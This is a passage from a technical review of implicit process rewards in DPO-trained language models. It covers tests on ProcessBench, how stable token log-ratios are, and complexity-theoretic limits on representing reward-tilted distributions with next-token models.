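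A scorer can choose the best solution without locating the errors in the others, so these results are weak evidence about individual steps. They also don't depend much on the log-ratio. When Yuan and colleagues left the reference out of the DPO version's scores, accuracy fell by about one point for the weakest generating model and usually rose slightly for the other two. Scoring with the log-probabilities of the original Llama model, which had no reward training on these data, reached 45.8%.

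The trained policies also can't have been close to the optimum for correctness. If the reward depends only on correctness and is higher for correct answers, the optimal policy solves at least as many problems as the original model. The original model solved 45.2% of the problems on a 500-problem test, but the DPO version solved only 25.8% and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. Their step scores were therefore not the true advantages for correctness, even though they helped to choose solutions.

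### Finding the first wrong step

A more direct test is *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark in which a model must find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Human experts supplied the labels, according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). Such labels often stop at the first error because it can be unclear what counts as correct in a step that builds on a wrong one, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains. The two-token example gives another reason to stop there, since the theory predicts that soft value changes little after a fatal error.

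The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. A model that labels every solution as correct scores zero.

Gao and colleagues compared several reward models that started from the same fine-tuned checkpoints. They sampled five solutions to each problem and kept one right and one wrong if both occurred. The table gives the average F1 over four sets of problems. EndoRM is a baseline that takes token scores from the fine-tuned model without further training. Q-RM is an explicit reward model trained on pairs of whole solutions. Like the other methods in the table, it uses no step labels.

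| Base model | EndoRM | Implicit process reward model | DPO | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.2 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

With the two smallest models, the log-ratios from DPO and from Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy method were worse at finding errors than the untrained baseline, but with Qwen3-8B they were more than 11 points better. Outcome training can therefore put useful information into the log-ratios of individual steps, but not reliably.

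Ranking whole solutions well didn't guarantee scoring individual steps well. In best-of-N tests with Qwen3-0.6B, DPO averaged 26.3% and Q-RM 27.1%, but Q-RM's F1 on *ProcessBench* was more than 10 points higher than DPO's.

The low scores may partly reflect a change of format, though they could also reflect poor division of credit between steps. Gao and colleagues trained on solutions divided into labelled actions such as "assess" and "verify", while *ProcessBench* uses ordinary prose steps, and implicit rewards are sensitive to wording even for whole responses. Testing on solutions that are in the training format and have their errors labelled would separate the two explanations.

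The scoring rule also affects the results. Yuan and colleagues' code scores a step by the total log-ratio from the start of the solution, which at the optimum measures how much the soft value has changed since the start. Gao and colleagues summed the log-ratios of only the tokens in the current step, which gives that step's advantage. With Qwen3-0.6B, their rule raised average F1 from 23.2 to 27.8 for DPO and from 23.8 to 25.4 for the cross-entropy method. The advantage reading predicts an improvement, because a strong start can keep the running total high after a mistake.

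Both rules turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, but this number is hard to interpret. If the reference solves a problem half the time, the average log-ratio of its correct solutions can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) under any policy. At the β of 0.05 used here, that is an implicit reward of 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into 0.509. So a "probability" barely above one half may be the highest possible average for correct solutions.

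Evaluators can also tune the threshold that separates right steps from wrong ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used one of the four sets of problems to choose each model's scoring method and threshold, so its scores are hard to compare with those from a fixed rule.

The best process reward models score much higher than DPO. *GPRM* (2026) lists an average F1 of 42.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B and 65.2 for R-PRM-7B-SFT. The first score is about the same as that of DPO with Qwen3-8B. These models differ from Gao and colleagues' in base model and training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using a log-ratio. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step labels remain particularly important on this benchmark. The strongest model in its comparison was trained on a large additional set of step labels.

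### Training every partial response

Gao and colleagues' own method, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. At each point in a solution, training raises the average log-ratio per token so far if the final answer was right and lowers it if the answer was wrong. A partial solution that often leads to correct answers should therefore get a high score. IPVRM had the highest average F1 for all four base models, beating DPO by 3 to 11 points. This shows that a log-ratio can hold better information about steps than DPO training gives it. However, an IPVRM model can't be used to test the original prediction, because its loss has a different optimum.

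Even IPVRM's scores are weak evidence about single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points and had the policy finish each one once from each of the five most likely next tokens. Over 2,500 such branches, the correlation between a token's change in score and the correctness of the final answer was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The accumulated score itself predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

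The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against the token-by-token reading than it appears. The policy solved about a third of these problems, so the outcomes had a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the choice of token typically changed the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even perfect token scores would correlate with outcomes at only about 0.11. Sampling many completions from each branch instead of one would make the test much stronger.

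### Using step scores in reinforcement learning

PRIME, a 2025 method, uses implicit process rewards during policy training. It keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, each labeled right or wrong, so the step scores can adjust as the policy changes.

Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO trained on final answers alone, using five mathematics benchmarks and eight answers per problem. PRIME's average accuracy was higher with both Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5% for the small one, and 34.4% against 33.5% for the large one) but lower with both Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%). These differences are small and come from single training runs, so they don't establish a benefit.

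Adding DPO-based token scores to GRPO also improved accuracy for two base models and reduced it for the other two. Adding IPVRM's scores improved accuracy for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. This fits IPVRM's better results on *ProcessBench*, but accuracy after training is indirect evidence about token scores, because a reward model can help by scoring whole solutions better even if it divides credit between tokens badly.

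### How stable the top-ranked tokens are

If token log-ratios measured advantages, the ranking of tokens by log-ratio should settle as the policy approaches its optimum. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked this ranking during ordinary DPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples. They saved 15 checkpoints and computed the token log-ratios for 200 samples at each one. Only 56% of the tokens in the top 20% by absolute log-ratio early in training were also in the top 20% late in training. Two random selections of that size would share about 20% of their tokens.

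The Se-DPO paper reports a lower overlap of 33.6% for token credit, the weight its method gives each token in the loss. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the reference is about the next token. The figure compares the top fifth of tokens by credit early in a separate Se-DPO run with the top fifth at the end. It shows that the learned weights changed a lot, but it does not measure raw log-ratios under DPO.

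Neither figure is strong evidence against the advantage reading, which applies only at the optimum. Early in training, the policy has barely moved and noise can easily change the ranking. A more informative test would compare the final checkpoints of two runs that differ only in random data order. If their top-ranked tokens overlapped little, at least one of the rankings would be unreliable.

In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's log-ratio varied over the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference's entropy, so log-ratios were noisiest where the reference was uncertain. They also cite earlier work in which token log-ratios gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks.

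Updating the credit throughout training produced better chat models than freezing it early. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6%, compared with 41.2% for frozen credit and 40.8% for DPO. However, its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, was 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO. These results don't show that the credited tokens were the ones that mattered to the judges. Because Se-DPO in effect gives each token its own β, the whole-response formula with a single β doesn't apply to its models either.

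### Designing a sound test

A test of token scores should begin with whole responses, because if their total log-ratios don't track the reward, the per-token log-ratios can't be the advantages for that reward.

The most direct check compares each step's log-ratio with an independent estimate of the change in soft value. As *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) points out, completions from the reference are enough to compute this kind of process reward, though sampling them from many points in many responses is costly. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tester needs only p, the share of the reference's completions that are correct:

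V_t = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β))

When β is small, the predicted log-ratio of a step is close to log(p after the step / p before it), where p is the success rate, unless either rate is almost zero. For example, at β = 0.1, a step that lowers the success rate from 60% to 30% should have a log-ratio of about −0.69. If each rate is estimated from 200 completions, the standard error of that prediction is about 0.12.

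Planting errors in correct solutions takes less work. The tester changes one number or operation at a randomly chosen step in each solution and checks how often that step has the lowest log-ratio. With eight steps per solution, guessing would pick the changed step 12.5% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points over 400 solutions. Each solution also needs a control edit that leaves it correct, such as renaming a variable or substituting an equivalent expression. If the control edits lower the log-ratio as much as the errors do, a low log-ratio indicates unusual text rather than an error.

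Datasets with labelled steps can show whether the results extend to natural mistakes. *ProcessBench* marks the first error, and *PRMBench* (2025) has 83,456 step labels for 6,216 problems, grouped by type of error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) warns that *PRMBench* draws on the older PRM800K dataset, so a fair test should exclude models trained on PRM800K.

Step labels and advantages can disagree even when the fine-tuned model is exactly optimal. A wrong step has an advantage close to zero if the reference model nearly always corrects it later, and a valid step can have a clearly negative advantage if it leads into a difficult calculation. The tester should estimate success rates for at least some of the labelled steps before counting such disagreements as failures.

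Token rarity needs its own control because a token's reference probability limits how high its log-ratio can go. A token with a reference probability of 0.9 can't have a log-ratio above 0.11, but one with a probability of 0.001 can reach 6.9. The tester should match planted errors with control edits that have similar reference probability and entropy, and report how well the reference's log-probability alone detects the errors. The log-ratio has to beat this baseline to show that training added information about errors.

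Position can also inflate the score, because if most first errors in a dataset occur near the same step, a rule that always picks that step will do well. Planting errors at random positions removes this advantage. For natural errors, the tester can report the accuracy of the best rule based on position alone. Step length matters too, because a longer step sums the noise from more tokens. A regression of step log-ratio on the error label, controlling for rarity, entropy, position and length, would show how much of the apparent link between the two remains.

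## Judging whether a next-token model can represent the predicted distribution

A model can miss the predicted line because its training stopped too early, or because no network of its kind could fit the tilted distribution π*. Probability theory guarantees that some next-token model fits π* exactly, but running that model may take an impossibly long time.

### The exact next-token form

Every distribution over strings factors into next-token probabilities. For π*, each one is the reference model's next-token probability multiplied by exp(change in soft value/β). Soft values are hard to compute because each requires a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, the sum for the whole response has 10⁵⁰ terms.

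Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe the two ways of writing π* and how to convert one into the other. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The tilted distribution has this form, with log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β as the score. An autoregressive model, which is what most language models are, instead scores each possible next token and applies a softmax at every position. The conversion from whole-response scores to token scores starts at the end of the response:

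1. Score each possible last token by its reference log-probability plus r/β for the completed response.
2. Exponentiate these scores, add them up and take the logarithm. This is the soft value, divided by β, of the partial response before that token.
3. Score each token one position earlier by its reference log-probability plus the value of the partial response it leads to.
4. Repeat until the first token. The value before it is log Z.

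In the earlier two-token example, where only "bb" earns a reward and β is 1, the soft value is ln 5 if the first token is b and 0 if it is a. The reference gives each first token a probability of 0.5, so the scores are ln 2.5 for b and ln 0.5 for a, and π* starts with b 83% of the time.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the correspondence between token scores and whole-response scores is one-to-one. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T, converting token scores into whole-response scores takes time proportional to VT, while the reverse takes time proportional to V^T.

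A real network only approximates the exact token scores. If every score is within ε of its exact value, each token's log-probability is wrong by at most 2ε, and the log-probability of a T-token response by at most 2Tε. Blondel and colleagues prove the same limit for the KL divergence between the network's distribution and π*, in both directions:

KL ≤ 2T × (largest error in any token score)

For 500-token responses and score errors of up to 0.01, the upper limit on the divergence is 10. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 would require errors below 0.0001. The real divergence is usually much smaller than the limit because errors partly cancel. A tester can't calculate the limit for a large model, since the largest error could occur in text that nobody would sample.

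They also cite a theorem that some transformer, the standard network for language models, can make the error as small as desired. The theorem requires the network's width to grow with the vocabulary, and it doesn't show that training would find the right parameters.

Their experiments used tiny synthetic languages, for which they could compute log Z exactly. An autoregressive transformer and an energy-based one trained on the same data reached the same loss, with nearly identical learning curves. A next-token model can therefore learn to account for later tokens from examples of complete responses, without computing a soft value. Reinforcement learning is harder because it provides a reward but no examples drawn from π*.

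### What failure looks like

Suppose a policy in the two-token example accounts for the reward only when choosing the last token. It starts with a or b equally often, as the reference does. After a first b, it chooses another b nine times as often as an a.

| String | Reward | Probability under π* | Probability without lookahead | Log-ratio without lookahead | Log-ratio minus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
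| aa | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0.083 | 0.05 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| bb | 2.197 | 0.750 | 0.45 | 0.588 | −1.609 |

The probability of "bb" is 0.45 instead of 0.75. The log-ratios of "bb" and "ba" still differ by ln 9, as the theory predicts. But the log-ratios of "ba" and "aa" differ by 1.61, even though the two strings have the same reward. The last column should contain the constant −1.099 in every row, but its value depends on the first token.

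The cause would not be clear from standard statistics. Pair accuracy is 100%, because "bb" has the highest log-ratio. The correlation of 0.60 and the slope of 0.51 instead of 1 could easily look like the result of too little training.

The error comes from normalising at every token instead of once per response. Research on power sampling, a way to improve a model's reasoning without training it, addresses the same error. The power distribution raises each response's probability to a power α and renormalises. This is the tilted distribution with reward log π_ref(y|x) and β = 1/(α − 1). Sampling at temperature 1/α instead applies the power and renormalises at each token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the per-token normalising terms is the same for every string.

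*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely completions, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Suppose the first token can be *a*, with probability 0.4 and one possible completion, or *b*, with probability 0.6 and three equally likely completions. With α = 2, the probability of starting with *a* is 57% under the power distribution and 31% under low-temperature sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the power distribution's exact next-token probabilities equal the low-temperature ones multiplied by a factor for the expected likelihood of the completions, then renormalised.

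Word filters have the same problem. Suppose the reward rules out any response containing "malaria". *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ideal distribution would make a beginning such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely. A filter that removes the word only when it is about to appear leaves the probability of that beginning unchanged.

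### Comparing early and late divergence

The example suggests testing for missing lookahead by comparing pairs of responses that diverge early with pairs that diverge late. When two responses share their first tokens, the normalising terms for those tokens cancel. A policy that looks only a few tokens ahead will therefore fit pairs that diverge near the end but not those that diverge near the beginning.

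1. Generate a response from the reference, cut it at a random point, and have the reference complete it twice.
2. For each pair of completed responses, compute d = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) − (r₁ − r₂)/β, where ℓ is the log-ratio of the whole response.
3. Compare the typical size of d for pairs with many tokens after the cut and pairs with few.

At the exact optimum, d is zero no matter where the cut falls. In the example without lookahead, d is zero for "bb" and "ba", which diverge late, but −1.61 for "ba" and "aa", which diverge early.

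Random errors in token probabilities also add up over the tokens after the cut, so a larger d for early cuts doesn't prove that lookahead is missing. The direction of the error helps distinguish the two causes, because a policy without lookahead gives too little probability to beginnings with good prospects. A tester can estimate the soft value of each branch just after the cut by sampling completions from the reference. If d tends to be negative when the first branch has the higher soft value, lookahead is missing, since random errors wouldn't produce that pattern.

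Another check is to train a control policy from the same reference with the same β, but on a reward that depends only on how the response begins. The exact policy for this reward needs almost no lookahead, so the trained control's values of d show how much error to expect from causes other than lookahead.

The slope can help to distinguish undertraining from missing lookahead. Both flatten the line for pairs that diverge early, but only undertraining would normally flatten it for pairs that diverge late. In the example, the slope is exactly 1 between "bb" and "ba", which diverge at the second letter, and 0.27 between "bb" and "aa", which diverge at the first.

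### Rewards for which lookahead is infeasible

If certain conjectures in complexity theory are true, some tilted distributions have no practical next-token form. A computation is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input. A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but if P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no efficient method can always tell whether a formula is satisfiable.

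Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are an efficient reference and an efficient yes-or-no check for which no efficient next-token model has the same distribution as the filtered model. The filtered model is the reference restricted to responses that pass the check, and it is the limit of π* as β approaches zero. In the proof, the reference writes a formula followed by a proposed assignment, and the check tests whether the assignment satisfies the formula. A next-token model that matched the filtered model would give a formula nonzero probability only if the formula was satisfiable, so anyone could test satisfiability by multiplying the model's probabilities for the formula's tokens.

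The proof adapts that of a 2021 theorem about next-token models in general. The theorem holds for any amount of training data and computation, as long as the number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. It assumes that satisfiability can't be solved efficiently even with a separate circuit designed for each input length, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

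Computing Z can be hard even when the reward is very simple. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026), the reward only requires a response to have a certain length. The reference model writes a random assignment for a fixed formula, then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula and adds one more token if it doesn't. The probability of the shorter length is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing Z for that length is equivalent to counting the formula's solutions. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, so it is infeasible if P ≠ NP. This result applies to computing exact probabilities from a given reference model. It doesn't rule out training a separate network for the constrained task, as some systems that fill gaps in music do.

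Pachet and Roy also identify easy cases. A requirement about the beginning of a response needs no lookahead. If the reference is a Markov model, which chooses each token using only a limited summary of the previous text, a standard algorithm can compute exact soft values for keyword and length requirements. This makes a Markov model useful for checking a test before applying it to a neural network.

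A tester needs only a close approximation, so limits on approximation matter more than limits on exact matching. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) characterises the distributions that efficient left-to-right generation can approximate with a small KL(π*‖π) as those with a small "next-block pseudoentropy gap". The gap measures how much more random the tokens can appear, to any efficient test given the preceding text, than they really are.

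If factoring is hard, a left-to-right model can't closely match the distribution of large numbers followed by their prime factors. A program can easily generate such text by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a left-to-right model has to write the product first and then factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this example, assuming that the product of two large random primes is hard to factor in nearly all cases. Arnon and colleagues generalise it to f(X) followed by X, where f is any one-way function (easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs). A left-to-right model with a KL divergence of e bits would recover X from f(X) with probability at least 2^(−e), so the divergence can't stay small as X gets longer. A tilted distribution can take this form if the reference model generates random strings, the reward is high only when f maps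 the second string to the first, and β is very small.

None of these assumptions has been proved or refuted. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and a proof that one-way functions exist would settle it, because their existence implies P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, requires exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hardness results above still hold, because they assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. If an algorithm is faster but still not polynomial, the hard cases are just longer.

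### How far the results apply to ordinary rewards

The amount of lookahead that π* requires depends heavily on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, rejection sampling can draw an exact sample from π* by keeping each reference response with probability exp((r − 1)/β), which takes at most exp(1/β) attempts on average. This limit is about 22,000 at a β of 0.1 and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at a β of 0.01, regardless of response length.

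Estimating a soft value from random completions takes a similar amount of computation. At a β of 0.1, a next-token model could in principle come close to π* by simulating tens of thousands of completions or more for each candidate token. This would be extremely slow, but the number of completions would not grow exponentially with length. π* therefore becomes hard to approximate when β is very small compared with the range of rewards.

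Satisfiability shows the difference between exact and approximate matches. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and one solution, and β is again 0.1. While π* writes the formula, the existence of the solution changes the log-ratio by only about 10⁻²⁶, so a policy that ignores the solution has a KL divergence from π* of almost zero. But the correct solution should have a log-ratio of almost 10, and a policy that checks the formula only before the last variable gives it a log-ratio of at most 0.69. This failure would show up in a test on correct responses but not in one on typical samples.

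Some limits don't depend on unproved conjectures, because they treat the reward as a black box. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers algorithms that can use the reference, β and individual reward scores but have no value function. The number of scores they need grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which is large when π* favours responses the reference rarely produces. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that sampling time can grow exponentially with response length, even with an approximate reward model for partial responses. In its hard cases, the good responses lie on a hidden branch that an algorithm can find only by guessing.

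Ordinary rewards usually have structure that a network can learn from examples. The first sentences of a story, for instance, give some indication of its final tone. Mathematics and programming are closer to the hard cases, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Even there, the worst-case proofs don't show that a typical training problem is hard, so a tester has to measure how far the model's distribution is from the predicted one.

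### What reasoning tokens change

Many models write intermediate reasoning before the final answer, which can remove some of these obstacles. A standard language model's only record of its random choices is the text it has written. Arnon and colleagues prove that a generator with k bits of private memory can be replaced by one without any, but their construction makes the circuit about 2^k times as large. Reasoning tokens can store this information in the text. In the factoring example, a model could choose two primes in its reasoning, multiply them, and write the product and its factors as the answer.

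Intermediate tokens can also break a calculation into simpler steps. A parity function determines whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor can compute any such function if it writes intermediate tokens, and that the number required grows only logarithmically.

This doesn't make it easier for the model to match the prediction for the full response. If the response includes the reasoning, π* is a distribution over reasoning and answer together, and the probability of the first reasoning token still depends on every possible continuation. π* also preserves the reference's relative probabilities for all responses with the same reward, so a policy that learns a better way to reason departs from π* if the reference rarely reasons that way.

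If the reward depends only on the answer and the answers are short, a tester can count how often each answer occurs, as Song and Zhu did for short choices, and compare how well these frequencies fit the prediction with the fit for full responses. A good fit for answers and a poor fit for full responses would mean that training had changed the model's reasoning in ways the reward did not require. Blondel and colleagues leave open how such reasoning affects what autoregressive models can express.

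### Separating limited capacity from unfinished training

Training can be slow even when a model can represent the predicted distribution, so slow progress is not evidence of limited capacity. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the policy has a separate adjustable score for every response, so it can represent any distribution, and training uses exact gradients. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and a less rewarding one 1/3. At first, the best response becomes exponentially less likely relative to the less rewarding one, even though the average reward keeps rising. Training then needs a very large number of steps to reverse this.

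A better way to test capacity is to train two copies of the reference model, one by reinforcement learning on the reward and the other by next-token prediction on exact samples from π*. Rejection sampling can supply these samples if β isn't too small. If only the copy trained on exact samples fits π*, the network has enough capacity and the reinforcement learning run failed to reach π*.

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, ran an early version of this comparison on binary strings of 30 symbols. The target was a small network's distribution tilted by features such as whether the string contained a particular pattern. They trained recurrent networks to match it, either on exact samples or with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which needs only the target's unnormalised scores. Both methods matched the target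 almost perfectly, and their average losses on test data differed by less than 2%. The network had enough capacity to represent this simple target, and DPG could train it to do so without exact samples.

If the copy trained on exact samples also fails, it may still have had too little data. Kim and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to write 30-token texts containing "amazing", which the original model did only 0.23% of the time. Supervised training on original samples that contained the word stopped improving, but DPG reached a better fit with the same network and sampling budget, so the network's capacity did not cause the plateau. A budget of 800,000 samples would have supplied only about 1,800 texts with the word.

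Kim and colleagues also prove an identity that shows what kind of error remains. With π_f for the filtered model,

KL(π_f‖π) = −log(pass rate of π) + KL(π_f‖π restricted to passing responses)

The pass-rate term measures how much probability the policy still gives to failing responses, and the remaining divergence measures whether it gives the passing responses the right proportions. The best Gemma-2B policy, which started DPG from a prompt asking for the word, had a pass rate of 41.6%, which lowered the pass-rate term from 6.07 to 0.88. In a second task, GPT-2 had to write positive endings for stories with negative openings. Its pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, and the pass-rate term fell from 5.30 to 1.18. These policies had learned much of the required lookahead but were still measurably short of the target. Longer runs and larger networks would help show whether capacity was responsible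 for the remaining gap.

A further experiment varies how much lookahead is needed but keeps the rest of the prediction the same. One policy gets a reward of 1 if its response begins with a word from a chosen list, and another if its response ends with a word from a second list. The tester chooses the lists so that the reference model meets each requirement equally often, say 5% of the time. With the same β, both policies then have the same log Z and the same predicted log-ratios for passing and failing responses. The first word's probability is easy to compute, but *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that computing the probability that a text ends in "love" requires a sum over all possible texts with that ending.

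If the policy fits the reward for beginnings but not the one for endings, either the network can't account for later tokens when choosing earlier ones, or reinforcement learning failed to train it to do so. To find out which, a third copy of the model can be trained on exact samples from the distribution predicted for the endings reward. A good fit would show that the network is capable and that reinforcement learning fell short. If the fit stays poor with more samples and longer training but improves with a larger network, limited capacity is the likely cause.
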